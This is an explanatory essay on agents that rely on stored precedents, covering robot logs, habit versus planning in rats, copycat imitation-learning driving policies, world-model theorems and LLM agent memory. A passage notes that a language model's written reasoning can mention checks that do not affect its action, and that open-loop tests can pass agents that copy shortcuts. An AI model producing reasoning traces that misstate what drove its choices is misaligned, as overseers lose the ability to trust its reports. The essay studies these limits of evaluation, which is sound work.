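Looking takes time and can help only if it might change what the robot does. If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the robot averages p(k) using the log alone. After one look, it averages q if it follows the camera and p(k) if it follows the log. The look gains q − p(k) when the camera is more reliable, and otherwise nothing. If we subtract 0.1 from the score for the time each look takes, the robot should drive using the log alone for 22 steps in the quiet building, but look from the second step in the busy one.

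The answer changes when the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. If hitting a closed door is ten times as bad as stopping needlessly at an open one, the robot should drive only when it is more than 91% sure the door is open. In the quiet building, the log alone justifies that much confidence for just four steps.

This calculation covers only one trip, but a look also gives the robot evidence about h that it can use on later trips. A robot that has stopped looking no longer gets that evidence, so it can't discover that its building has become busier.

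### Choosing between a stored value and a fresh calculation

Thinking has costs too. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain computes the value of an action in both of the ways described in the previous section and uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. One controller, the cache, stores values as a model-free learner does. The other searches through a tree of possible consequences. Each produces an average and a variance for the value of every action, and the controller with the smaller variance supplies the value on which the animal acts. (The variance measures ignorance about the value, not luck. If a rat knows that a lever pays exactly half the time, the next payoff is unpredictable but the lever's value is certain.)

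Search makes better use of scarce data than a cache does, because a cache carries information about a reward back only one step at a time. But search also adds error at every step, because a real brain or computer can't explore every branch. Both controllers discount old observations because the task may have changed, so their estimates always remain somewhat uncertain.

Daw, Niv and Dayan simulated a rat that presses a lever and then enters the food magazine, the compartment where pellets arrive. Early in training, search controlled both actions. After long training, the cache controlled the lever press, while search still controlled magazine entry, which is one step closer to the food. When the simulated rat could choose between a lever and a chain, each earning a different food, it had less experience with each action, and search kept control throughout. Real rats behave in much the same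 way. With two actions and two foods, their lever pressing stays sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Daw, Niv and Dayan acknowledge that the evidence on magazine entry is more limited.

On this account, both controllers pursue the same reward, and habit is often more accurate in a simple, familiar task. The account also predicts that unexpected changes to the task favour search, because they leave the animal with less relevant data.

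However, the arbitration's assessment of the cache is based only on data the cache has received. When an experimenter spoils the food in another cage, the variance of a well-trained cache stays low, so the cache keeps control even though it is now wrong.

The rule doesn't save time either. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes both systems as finishing their estimates before the more certain one decides. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest a less demanding variant that weighs benefit against effort at each step of the search and uses a stored value when further search isn't worth it.

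How animals arbitrate between planning and model-free learning is unsettled, and *Goals and Habits in the Brain* calls for much more work on it. One experiment with people, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, found more planning as a task grew more complex, which fits the account. But when the task was both complex and uncertain, participants fell back on model-free learning, which is risky because old values may be wrong in an uncertain task.

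### Remembering the choice but not the reason

Agents often remember a decision but forget their reasons for it. In *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, Hirshleifer and Welch (2002) modelled a person or firm that remembers its past actions but not why it took them, and compared it with one that remembers everything. In a stable environment, the forgetful agent is more likely to continue an old policy, which they call inertia. In a volatile environment, it can be less likely to continue, which they call impulsiveness. In the stable case, the extra inertia is the agent's best response to having forgotten its reasons.

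A made-up example shows how the same loss of memory can have opposite effects. The robot's log records that it chose the east corridor, but not whether it relied on weak evidence, which is right 60% of the time, or strong evidence, which is right 95% of the time. The two were equally common, so the old choice had a 77.5% chance of being right. New evidence that is right 70% of the time now favours the west corridor.

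If nothing in the building changes, a robot that remembers its reasons for choosing the east corridor will stay with it when the evidence was strong and switch when the evidence was weak. A robot that has lost those reasons can only compare 77.5% with 70%, so it always stays with the east corridor.

Suppose the best corridor changes as often as the doors in the busy building, and one step has passed. Strong old evidence is then right 77% of the time and weak old evidence 56%, with an average of 66.5%. The robot that remembers its reasons still stays when they were strong. The forgetful robot always switches, because 66.5% is less than 70%.

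An agent that keeps to an old decision may therefore be reasoning well from a poor note. Making it more willing to change its mind would help when the old evidence was weak but hurt when it was strong. Storing the evidence would help in both cases. Hirshleifer and Welch also conclude that organisational routines should matter more in stable environments than in volatile ones, which matches the calculation for the door.

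### When blind repetition pays

An agent can be more stubborn still and repeat a choice simply because it made that choice before. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, used simulated evolution to find out when this pays. Their agents repeatedly chose between two options, A and B, with different chances of a reward. The probability of choosing A increased with

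β(Q_A − Q_B) + φ(C_A − C_B)

Q is the stored value of an option, as before, and C tracks how often the agent has recently chosen it, whatever the reward. The number β sets how strongly values influence the choice. If φ is positive, the agent tends to repeat itself regardless of results, a tendency Hoxha and colleagues call gradual perseveration. If φ is negative, it tends to alternate.

Each run had 1,000 agents and lasted 200 generations. In every generation, the 5% of agents that chose the better option least often over 160 trials left no descendants, and the top 5% left two each. The researchers ran every environment 100 times.

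Perseveration did best in settled conditions. When the agents had 80 trials with each pair of options, φ ended up positive in every run. It was positive in 84% of runs when the options gave rewards 95% and 5% of the time, and in 80% when the rates were 95% and 45%. When the options were hard to tell apart, at 55% and 45%, φ was never positive. An agent that has found the better option benefits from ignoring an unlucky loss, but one that hasn't gets stuck on the worse one.

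In the nine environments where the two options swapped chances, φ never ended up positive. A single swap in 160 trials was enough to eliminate perseveration. The agents evolved to alternate instead, although this may be partly due to the design of the task. When there are only two options and they swap, switching after a long run is a reasonable guess even without any evidence.

The results for stable environments are less firm than those for changing ones. The same intermediate environment produced positive φ in 52% of runs in one set of simulations and 36% in another, and the share ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the starting values.

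The agents could also evolve a different kind of stubbornness, in which good surprises changed the stored value more than bad ones did. This bias usually persisted with one or seven swaps and disappeared only with 31. It also makes an agent repeat its choices, but the agent will still switch after enough losses. In a slowly changing building, a delivery robot could reasonably be somewhat reluctant to abandon a route, as long as failed deliveries counted against the route.

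### Why success in stable conditions cannot identify the agent

Since following precedent is often right in a stable world, a good record there is what one should expect from an agent that follows precedent. It is also what one should expect from an agent that weighs the evidence each time. The argument that success cannot distinguish them has three premises:

- The two policies choose the same actions in all the cases met so far.
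- The test draws its cases from the same conditions.
- The test scores only the actions.

Both policies therefore get the same score. By Bayes' rule, if each policy would produce the observed record with the same probability, the record does not change the odds between them, whether it covers ten trips or ten thousand. The record is still evidence that the agent is competent, so it is useful for deciding whether the robot works in this building.

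In rats, damage to the dorsolateral striatum, or to its dopamine supply, appears to prevent habits from taking over. Daw, Niv and Dayan report that the affected animals learn to press a lever relatively normally. But when the experimenter devalues the food after long training, these rats press less, while normal rats keep pressing.

For the robots in the quiet building, the agreement can be exact. While an entry is no more than 12 steps old, the weighing robot follows the log even when its camera contradicts it, because the log is more reliable. If the door has closed in the meantime, the weighing robot drives at it just as the log-following robot does. (This assumes equal stakes and a single look.)

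### Natural variation and fresh test cases

No building is perfectly stable, so ordinary use will often eventually produce a case that distinguishes the two robots. But an unexpectedly closed door can do this only once the entries are old enough for the camera to be more reliable. As the last example shows, it reveals nothing while the entries are fresh.

Suppose one trip in 20 involves an entry that is 20 steps old, and the rest involve fresh ones. In the quiet building, the old entries are right 72% of the time. The weighing robot follows its camera on these trips and is right 80% of the time, so its overall success rate is only 0.4 percentage points higher. Detecting a gap that small from success rates alone would take tens of thousands of trips.

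An observer who sees the log, the camera reading and the action on each trip can do much better. The two robots would act differently on about 1.8% of trips, so about 160 trips have a 95% chance of including at least one such trip. Natural variation can therefore defeat the argument, provided that the observer looks for those trips instead of averaging over all of them. This evidence still shows only how the robot handles the kinds of change that happen to occur, such as doors opening and closing, and not how it would handle something it may never have met, such as a latch.

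Developers normally test systems on new cases, which rules out an agent that has memorised individual trips. An agent that relies on the log can still pass, because the log is just as reliable on new trips in the same building. For the same reason, a copycat policy, which predicts its next action from its previous one instead of from the scene, can do well on new recordings of ordinary driving.

### Reasoning traces and response times

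Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a test could examine this trace as well as the actions. If an agent writes that it is driving because its log contains the entry "door B is open", that is good evidence that it is following the log. A trace that mentions checking the camera is weaker evidence of a real check, because an agent trained on accounts of careful decisions can write such a trace whether or not the camera reading affects its choice. A single trace does not show whether a different reading would have changed the action.

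Response time might seem harder to fake. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) describes human choice as a competition between an efficient, inflexible system and a slower, more flexible one. On that account, a quick choice suggests a habit.

The inference depends on how the agent is built. If both controllers finish before the more certain one decides, as in the arbitration rule above, a habitual choice takes as long as a planned one. The weighing robot does a few multiplications that the log-following robot doesn't, but they take too little time to notice, and the log-following robot may spend far longer searching a large log. A language model can write several pages defending an answer it retrieved at the start, or answer briefly after a calculation that never appears in its text.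 A planner can also work out its route in advance and then follow it quickly.

The time an agent takes to act is informative if the experimenter already knows how long each method takes in that agent. Intervening on the mechanism is more direct. Smittenaar and colleagues disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in human participants, which shifted them towards model-free control. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. Such an experiment usefully goes beyond observing actions by changing a part of the system that is supposed to support planning and checking whether planning suffers.

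### What success under many changes would prove

Success across many sets of conditions should reveal more about an agent than success in one. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it does nearly as well as possible across a sufficiently wide set of distribution shifts.

A causal model, in their sense, is a map of which variables directly influence which others, with probabilities attached to each link. It can predict what happens when someone intervenes. For example, a model of correlations might record that door B tends to be closed when the caretaker's lamp is on, while a causal model also represents whether switching on the lamp would close the door.

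The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions by finding the points at which they change. For example, a robot with no camera gains 1 by driving through an open door, loses 1 by driving at a closed one, and gets 0 for stopping. The experimenter tells the robot that someone will force the door shut with probability m and otherwise leave the door alone. If the door is normally open with probability a, it is now open with probability (1 − m)a, and the robot should drive as long as this exceeds ½. The experimenter raises m until the robot stops. If it stops at m = 0.375, then 0.625 × a = 0.5, so a = 0.8.

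A robot that follows its log and always drives has no such switching point. It does worse as m approaches 1, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

The full proof applies mixtures of changes like this to every variable in the environment. If the agent's choices are always optimal, they determine the causal links and probabilities for everything that influences the outcome. If the agent falls short of the optimum by a small amount δ, called its regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose well under these shifts, with regret proportional to the model's error.

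The theorem needs several assumptions, and they matter for how far it applies to real agents:

- The agent must handle "local" changes to every environment variable, and random mixtures of them. A local change sets or alters a variable without consulting the others, as when someone forces a door shut.
- The agent must do so without retraining, though it knows what has changed. Richens and Everitt point out that coping with an unannounced change is harder, so an agent that manages it needs at least as much knowledge.
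- Some change must alter which decision is best. An agent with one action that is right everywhere needs no model.
- The agent's decision must not affect the outcome by changing the environment. Deciding whether the door is open enough to drive through qualifies, but pushing it open does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but have not proved it.

The result also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, in which some variable affects the outcome but never its average value. It applies only when the agent's goal stays fixed, so it doesn't cover the case in which the room behind door B becomes a meeting room.

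Nobody can make every local change to every variable in a real building. Richens and Everitt expect that success under a smaller set of shifts still implies some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. Success in one unchanged building is the extreme case, and it requires little causal knowledge, as the log-following robot shows.

### New goals in an unchanged world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned the problem round by fixing the environment and varying the goals. Their agent receives instructions such as "reach this state, then that one", with up to n subgoals in sequence. They assume that it can see the full state of the world, that there are finitely many states, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities governing the world never change. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least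 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A model of the environment's transition probabilities is then recoverable from its choices, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of the transition. If a push opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.20 for sequences of 10 subgoals, 0.06 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000.

The method again forces the robot to choose. The robot must push the closed door ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: that the door opens at most k times, or that it opens more than k times. A capable robot picks the more likely goal. If each push truly has a 0.8 probability of opening the door, "at most 7" has a 32% chance and "at most 8" has a 62% chance. The robot therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 8, which suggests a probability of about 0.8.

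Richens and colleagues proved that it is impossible to recover anything about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step. They also tested their method for recovering a model from an agent's choices, using trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the assumption of the theorem behind the method, but the method still recovered a model with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

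The agent needs different knowledge under each of the two theorems. If the caretaker's lamp and the door always change together, an agent can plan for new goals without knowing which one controls the other. It needs to know which one does once somebody interferes with either of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

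*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. The agent must now achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because otherwise it could toss a coin at the first move and reveal nothing. Oddly, the result holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states. In that world, moving at random after the first choice is the best strategy for these goals, and the agent may achieve one without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A robot whose goal is to make its camera return "open" may need to know less about doors than one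 whose goal is to open the door.

Even where the theorems apply, they concern what information a policy contains, not how the agent uses it. Richens and colleagues state that their proof doesn't show that an agent plans with its model. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would meet their conditions. Someone could extract accurate transition probabilities from the table, but the agent using it would still be looking up stored conclusions. After the caretaker fits a latch to door B, the table would still model the door as it was before the change.

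## Learned shortcuts: copying the last action and replaying memorised movements

An agent can follow precedent without a log or a stored plan, because training can teach a neural network to repeat its last action. The rule is stored in the weights, and the action it repeats comes from the recent history. Networks easily learn this rule in imitation learning, where a system learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it.

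Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a network to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. If a driving network gets only the current camera image o, it learns a policy π(a | o) for choosing an action a. But one image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, so designers often add the last few images, and the network learns π(a | h) from this history h. Unfortunately, those images also reveal what the expert was doing. If nothing has moved between two frames, the expert was probably braking.

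### Ninety-five frames in a hundred

Suppose a recording of a drive has 100 frames, and on each one the expert either brakes or presses the throttle. The expert repeats the previous action on 95 frames and changes it on 5. A network that always predicts the expert's previous action is right 95% of the time, while one that bases its predictions on the traffic lights and the other cars might be right only 90% of the time. Training favours the more accurate predictions, so it favours copying. Testing on new recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the expert repeats actions there too.

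In 100 hours of simulated driving, the controls barely changed from the previous frame in 69% of frames and changed substantially in 9% (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*).

A car driven by the copying network would never move again after stopping at a red light. Because the network's last action was to brake, it would keep braking even after the light turned green.

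Testing on a recording hides this failure because the network sees the expert's past actions instead of its own. When the light turns green in the recording, the network predicts "brake" and gets that frame wrong. On the next frame, the history contains the expert's throttle, so the network correctly predicts "throttle". On the road, the history contains the network's own braking, so it keeps predicting "brake".

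Copying can cause problems even when the network doesn't do it on every frame. Suppose the network runs at ten frames a second and, at a green light, stops repeating its last action on one frame in 200. The car then waits 20 seconds on average, while the test on recordings still counts about one wrong frame.

An open-loop evaluation tests the agent on recordings. It compares the agent's outputs with what the expert did, and those outputs do not affect what the agent sees next. In a closed-loop evaluation, on a road or in a simulator, the agent's actions help determine its next observation. The previous section argued that success under unchanged conditions cannot identify an agent that follows precedent, and an open-loop test guarantees such conditions. In a closed-loop test, the distribution shifts even if the town, traffic and lights are the same, because the network learned from histories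 of the expert's actions and now has to act on histories of its own.

### Causal confusion

The copying network is a special case of a problem that de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) described in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, one network is trained on images that show the road and a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. Another is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but the first learns to brake when the indicator is on, although the indicator is an effect of braking. The first network drives badly on the road, while the second drives well despite having less information.

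De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in two simple control tasks and three Atari games by giving the network the previous action as an input. In the games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match networks without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings more accurately but played worse.

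They also point to an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving the network the car's past positions lowered its error on held-out recordings from 0.989 to 0.834. But with this information, the car covered about half as much distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied a lot.

Their remedy is to find out which input features the expert was responding to. With n features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act on any of these sets, with the other features blanked out. They then try different sets in the environment and keep the features associated with high scores. In the two control tasks, this picked out the right features and closed most of the gap within tens of trial runs. It also improved play in all three games. The method works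 because a few closed-loop trials supply evidence that no amount of recorded expert driving contains. It needs input in which each feature stands for one thing, which a camera image doesn't provide without further processing.

Trial runs need some measure of success, which isn't always available. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, proposed varying the state in which the system starts and using the results to mask misleading features. This requires neither a score nor further questions to the expert. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks a feature that influenced the expert. They demonstrated it on two small control problems, both much simpler than driving.

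### Cars that don't restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) observed the stopped-car failure in CARLA, a driving simulator, and called it the inertia problem. Their network was given a single image, a navigation command and the car's speed. It received no past frames, but the speed was enough for it to learn a shortcut. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays stationary on the next frame, so the network learned to associate low speed with no throttle.

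A failed drive counted as an inertia failure if the car did not try to use the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Among networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of these failures rose with the amount of data. In most conditions, the networks trained on only 10 hours performed best. All the recordings came from one town, and more hours of ordinary driving mostly added more of the same behaviour.

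Removing the speed reading would cause another problem, because the network needs it to judge whether to speed up or slow down. Codevilla and colleagues instead made the image-processing part of the network predict the car's speed from the picture. This pushes the network to use visual clues, such as traffic lights and free space ahead, and to rely less on the speed reading. In a new town with new weather, successful drives rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic they went from 54% to 56%, which is within the variation between runs. These figures count all successful drives, so they don't show how much of the gain came from cars restarting. The researchers still saw cars that stayed put and don't regard the problem as solved.

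### Hiding the previous action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) focused on one form of causal confusion, the copycat policy, in which an agent learns to copy the last action. They expected it wherever an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the network can recover the last action from the observation history.

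To detect copying, researchers trained a small second network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone. A good expert is fairly predictable too, so they compared each imitator with the expert it had learned from. On each of six simulated robots, an imitator that saw two frames at a time was more predictable than the expert. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. The more an imitator's predictability exceeded the expert's, the worse it tended to perform. One imitator fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some imitators of a running robot never began to move.

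An obvious remedy is history dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the history during training so that the network can't depend on them. Mayank Bansal and colleagues had used it for a self-driving car, but it did badly on all six robots. Wen and colleagues explain that it was designed for a case where a single input revealed the past, whereas here that information was spread across many inputs.

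They instead removed the clue by training networks against each other. One network condenses the history into a summary, and another chooses the action from that summary. A third, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from the summary, while the first is trained to prevent this.

Erasing everything about the previous action from the summary can also erase the correct next action, since the two are the same when a car has been braking and should keep braking. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct next action. Hiding what the two actions have in common then no longer helps the first network against the adversary, so the network removes only the other information about the previous action. A separate penalty limits how much information the summary can carry.

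Hopper's average reward rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. A two-legged walker's reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. A simulated humanoid's reward rose only from 565 to 671, compared with 4,963 for the expert, so copying accounted for at most a small part of its poor performance.

With the adversary but without the extra penalty, the network's offline error in predicting the expert's next action on Hopper rose about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, while its reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683. A developer choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on recordings would have picked the one that copied the last action.

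### Predicting the change

Wen and colleagues had much less success with image inputs. Chuang and colleagues designed a two-stream network for this case. The memory stream takes the history and learns to predict the residual, the difference between the current action and the previous one (a_t − a_{t−1}). Copying the previous action means always predicting a residual of zero, which is wrong on the frames where the expert reacts to something. The policy stream takes the current image and a summary from the memory stream, and outputs the action. During training, errors in the policy stream don't update the memory stream, so they can't turn the summary back into a copy of the last action.

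The comparison in CARLA used 100 drives in dense traffic, with the same town and weather as the training data. None of the networks received the car's speed. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Method | Successful drives out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Current image only | 13.1 |
| Image history, no remedy | 34.1 |
| History dropout | 35.6 |
| Adversarial removal of the previous action | 31.2 |
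| Extra weight on frames where the action changes | 41.9 |
| Expert labels for situations the agent itself got into | 42.7 |
| Residual targets | 52.0 |

Discarding the history is the worst option here. The network with only the current image couldn't detect how anything was moving. The network with a history often stopped for an obstacle and never restarted, but it still completed more than twice as many drives.

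Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying directly. At moments when the car was moving and the network chose to keep going, they replaced the whole history with copies of the current image, as if the car had been standing still. A driver who sees a clear road should then set off. The network with no remedy stopped in 41% of cases, and the one with residual targets stopped in 16%. This is stronger evidence of copying than a success rate, because the test changed only the history and kept the current scene the same.

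Their explanation for the improvement is less certain. If information about the previous action causes the harm, a memory stream trained to predict that action should perform very badly. Yet that version completed 47.0 drives, with a spread of 5.1 between training runs, compared with 41.3 when the memory stream was trained to predict the current action. Much of the gain probably comes from keeping the two streams apart, and the residual target adds somewhat less. The memory stream also can't drive the car alone, since every drive failed when the researchers used only its predicted change added to the last action.

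### The same past with a new destination

Even after these remedies, open-loop tests continued to make driving systems look better than they were. Researchers have often compared such systems on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. In 2024, Zhiqi Li and colleagues published a paper asking whether "ego status", the car's own motion, is all that open-loop driving requires. According to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025), Zhiqi Li's team found that a simple network using ego status could beat the most elaborate systems.

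The result makes sense because a car usually carries on roughly as it was going, so a plan that extends its current motion will be close to what the human driver did. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that the elaborate systems use information about the road, though the result doesn't prove that they ignore it.

Zhou and colleagues built a closed-loop test that keeps the car's past and changes its destination. They took 3,888 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, kept the first second of each and added new goals that required turning, changing lane or going straight, which gave about 9,100 cases. They tested MTR, a planner trained by imitation that proposes six possible paths, each with a probability.

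A planner may replay a whole memorised movement, not just copy its last action. If most cars in the training data went straight on at a crossing, it may do the same even when its goal is to the left. MTR reached its destination in 51% of drives with the original goals, and in 21% with the larger set of goals when it followed its most probable path. The number of goals more than doubled, but the number of successes changed little, from about 1,980 to 1,870, so the planner seems to have driven much as before.

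Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the test is unfair, because MTR picks its most probable path without considering the goal. When they instead used whichever of the six paths came nearest the goal, MTR succeeded in 31% of cases. In another 45%, the car got stuck, meaning it didn't reach the goal, crash or leave the road.

The drop from 51% to 31% is still not a clean measure of memorised driving. The new routes may simply be harder, and no human drove them, so there is no human score for comparison. (On the original goals, replaying the human's own driving succeeded 82% of the time when the other cars reacted to it by a simple rule.)

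Zhou and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The car now reached its goal in 50% of cases and got stuck in only 1%. But it collided in 22% of cases, up from 16%, and left the road in 27%, up from 9%. When they used reinforcement learning without the imitation-trained features, the car reached its goal in just 4% of cases.

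### Policies that use their past too little

Some newer robot policies appear to have the opposite fault. The older imitators were mostly regression policies, which output a single best guess at the expert's action. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a sequence of actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared regression and diffusion policies on three simulated tasks, using a test like Wen and colleagues' of how predictable each action is from the previous one. They divided the prediction error for the expert's actions by the error for the policy's. A ratio above 1 suggests copying, and a ratio below 1 means the policy's actions depend less on the previous one than the expert's do.

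The regression policies scored above the expert's value of 1, as the earlier work would suggest. The diffusion policies scored roughly 10 to 100 times lower than the expert, even though they received 16 steps of history.

Past-token prediction is nearly the reverse of the adversarial remedy. The network has to output the actions it has already taken along with the ones it plans to take, so training pushes it to retain information about its past. When the robot acts, it can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what it did. This selection step raised success rates by about 5% on three difficult simulated tasks.

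Torne and colleagues tested past-token prediction on four real tasks that require memory. In one, the robot moves a block from one side to the other, so it has to remember where the block started. In another, it must deliver exactly two scoops. Policies with past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for policies without a history. Policies that had the history but not the extra training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. The copycat remedies could hurt performance on these tasks if they removed information the robot needs.

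However, a policy with a low ratio may still use its past. Clumsy, erratic movement is also hard to predict from the previous action, and the policies without past-token prediction had trouble grasping and placing objects. The ratio measures how repetitive the behaviour is, so swapping the history while keeping the scene fixed, as Chuang and colleagues did, would show more directly whether the history affects the policy's choice of action.

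Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, dispute how general the problem is. They trained close to 200 policies and found that long histories often work without special treatment. Torne and colleagues' type of network did badly, but one with cross-attention, which draws on the relevant parts of the input, did well on many tasks with the usual amount of data. When they reproduced past-token prediction, they found that some of its success came from freezing the image-processing part of the network, which Torne and colleagues had done to save memory.

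One of their tasks helps distinguish failures of memory from failures of pushing. A robot pushes a block to the centre of a table, moves away, then has to push it back to the side it came from. Policies with long histories often failed when trained on few demonstrations, but those that could push the block back at all usually chose the correct side. Their weakness was in pushing, which Agarwal and colleagues tentatively attribute to overfitting, meaning that the network had learned peculiarities of the few demonstrations. When data was scarce, training one network on a mixture of short and long histories improved success by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task.

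More demonstrations also helped, whereas more hours of driving had made the inertia problem worse. The two findings are compatible if new data helps only when it includes cases where repeating the last action is wrong. Neither experiment tested that explanation. Agarwal and colleagues also note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

A robot can repeat an action without copying it from its history. Agarwal and colleagues point out that policies with short histories can get stuck repeating the same failed movement. This can happen when a failed grasp leaves the scene looking as it did before. An observer might mistake this for copying, but removing more of the policy's history would not fix it.

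## Retrieved precedents and the lessons distilled from them

An imitation-trained driving network stores its precedents in its weights, where nobody can read them, while a language-model agent usually stores them as text in a memory that it can search and its developers can edit. The reuse of old decisions is therefore much easier to study in a language-model agent, because an experimenter can change or delete a stored answer and see what the agent does on the next task.

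### The memory loop

The agent receives a task, or query, and produces an execution, such as some code, a planned route or a series of commands. It stores the query and execution together as a record. When a new query arrives, a search program retrieves the records with the most similar queries. It usually turns each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. The agent reads the retrieved records as worked examples before acting. The model's weights never change, but the agent stores each new execution, which may become an example for a later task.

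This is case-based reasoning without the revise step, so nothing checks whether the old solution worked.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this loop in three agents, mostly running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions by writing code that searches health records. It faced 2,392 questions, began with 100 stored examples and read four of them for each question.
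- AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next three seconds. It faced 2,000 recorded situations, began with 180 examples and read one at a time.
- CIC-IoT Agent looks at features of network traffic and picks the type of attack from 34 labels. It faced 1,200 samples, began with 100 examples and read three at a time.

### Do agents follow what they retrieve?

For each task, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar the new query was to the retrieved one (input similarity) and how similar the new execution was to the retrieved one (output similarity). For EHRAgent, they measured input similarity by comparing embeddings and output similarity with a program that detects plagiarised code. The more similar the queries were, the more similar the executions were, a pattern they call experience-following. It appeared in all three agents, and also when AgentDriver ran on the larger models GPT-4o and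 DeepSeek-V3.

The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying. Two nearly identical questions usually have nearly identical right answers, so an agent that worked out every answer afresh would show the same pattern. The published curves also plot running averages over a whole run, which can drift upwards together for other reasons. For AgentDriver, the paper's appendix even defines output similarity as the closeness of the planned path to the correct path, which would measure accuracy and not copying. (This may be a slip in the description.)

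Changing the stored answers gives better evidence than the correlation does. Xiong and colleagues let AgentDriver retrieve the same examples as before but replaced the paths stored in them with the correct ones, and its success rate changed immediately. When they instead added random errors to the paths in its starting memory, its performance dropped within 500 tasks. The stored answers therefore affect what the agent does.

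### What to store

If an agent follows its records, its performance depends on which records it keeps. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for adding records. A fixed memory adds none, while "add all" stores every execution. Under coarse selection, a language model decides whether an execution is good enough to store. Strict selection compares each execution with the known right answer, as a stand-in for a human checker.

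| Policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add all | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Coarse selection | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict selection | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

EHRAgent did worse with about 2,400 unchecked records than with its original 100. With about 1,000 checked records, it did nearly three times as well as with the unchecked ones. Checking new records with a coarse judge helped EHRAgent a lot, but AgentDriver did worse with the coarse judge than with no new records. The network-traffic agent's performance hardly changed under any of the policies for adding records.

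Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to error propagation. The agent copies an error from a retrieved record, stores its own faulty execution, and later copies that. A simplified calculation shows how this degrades a good starting memory. Suppose the agent copies its retrieved example half the time and otherwise works out the answer itself, with a 30% chance of being right. While every example is correct, its accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%. If it stores everything and then draws on those new records, only 65% of its examples are correct, and its accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 47.5%. Accuracy falls to 38.8% in the next round, and its lead over the 30% the agent would achieve without a memory keeps halving with each round.

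With strict selection, every example stays correct and accuracy remains at 65%. Accuracy can also rise as the memory grows, because a larger memory is more likely to contain a close match, and the agent copies close matches more often. If the agent copied 80% of the time, it would be right 86% of the time.

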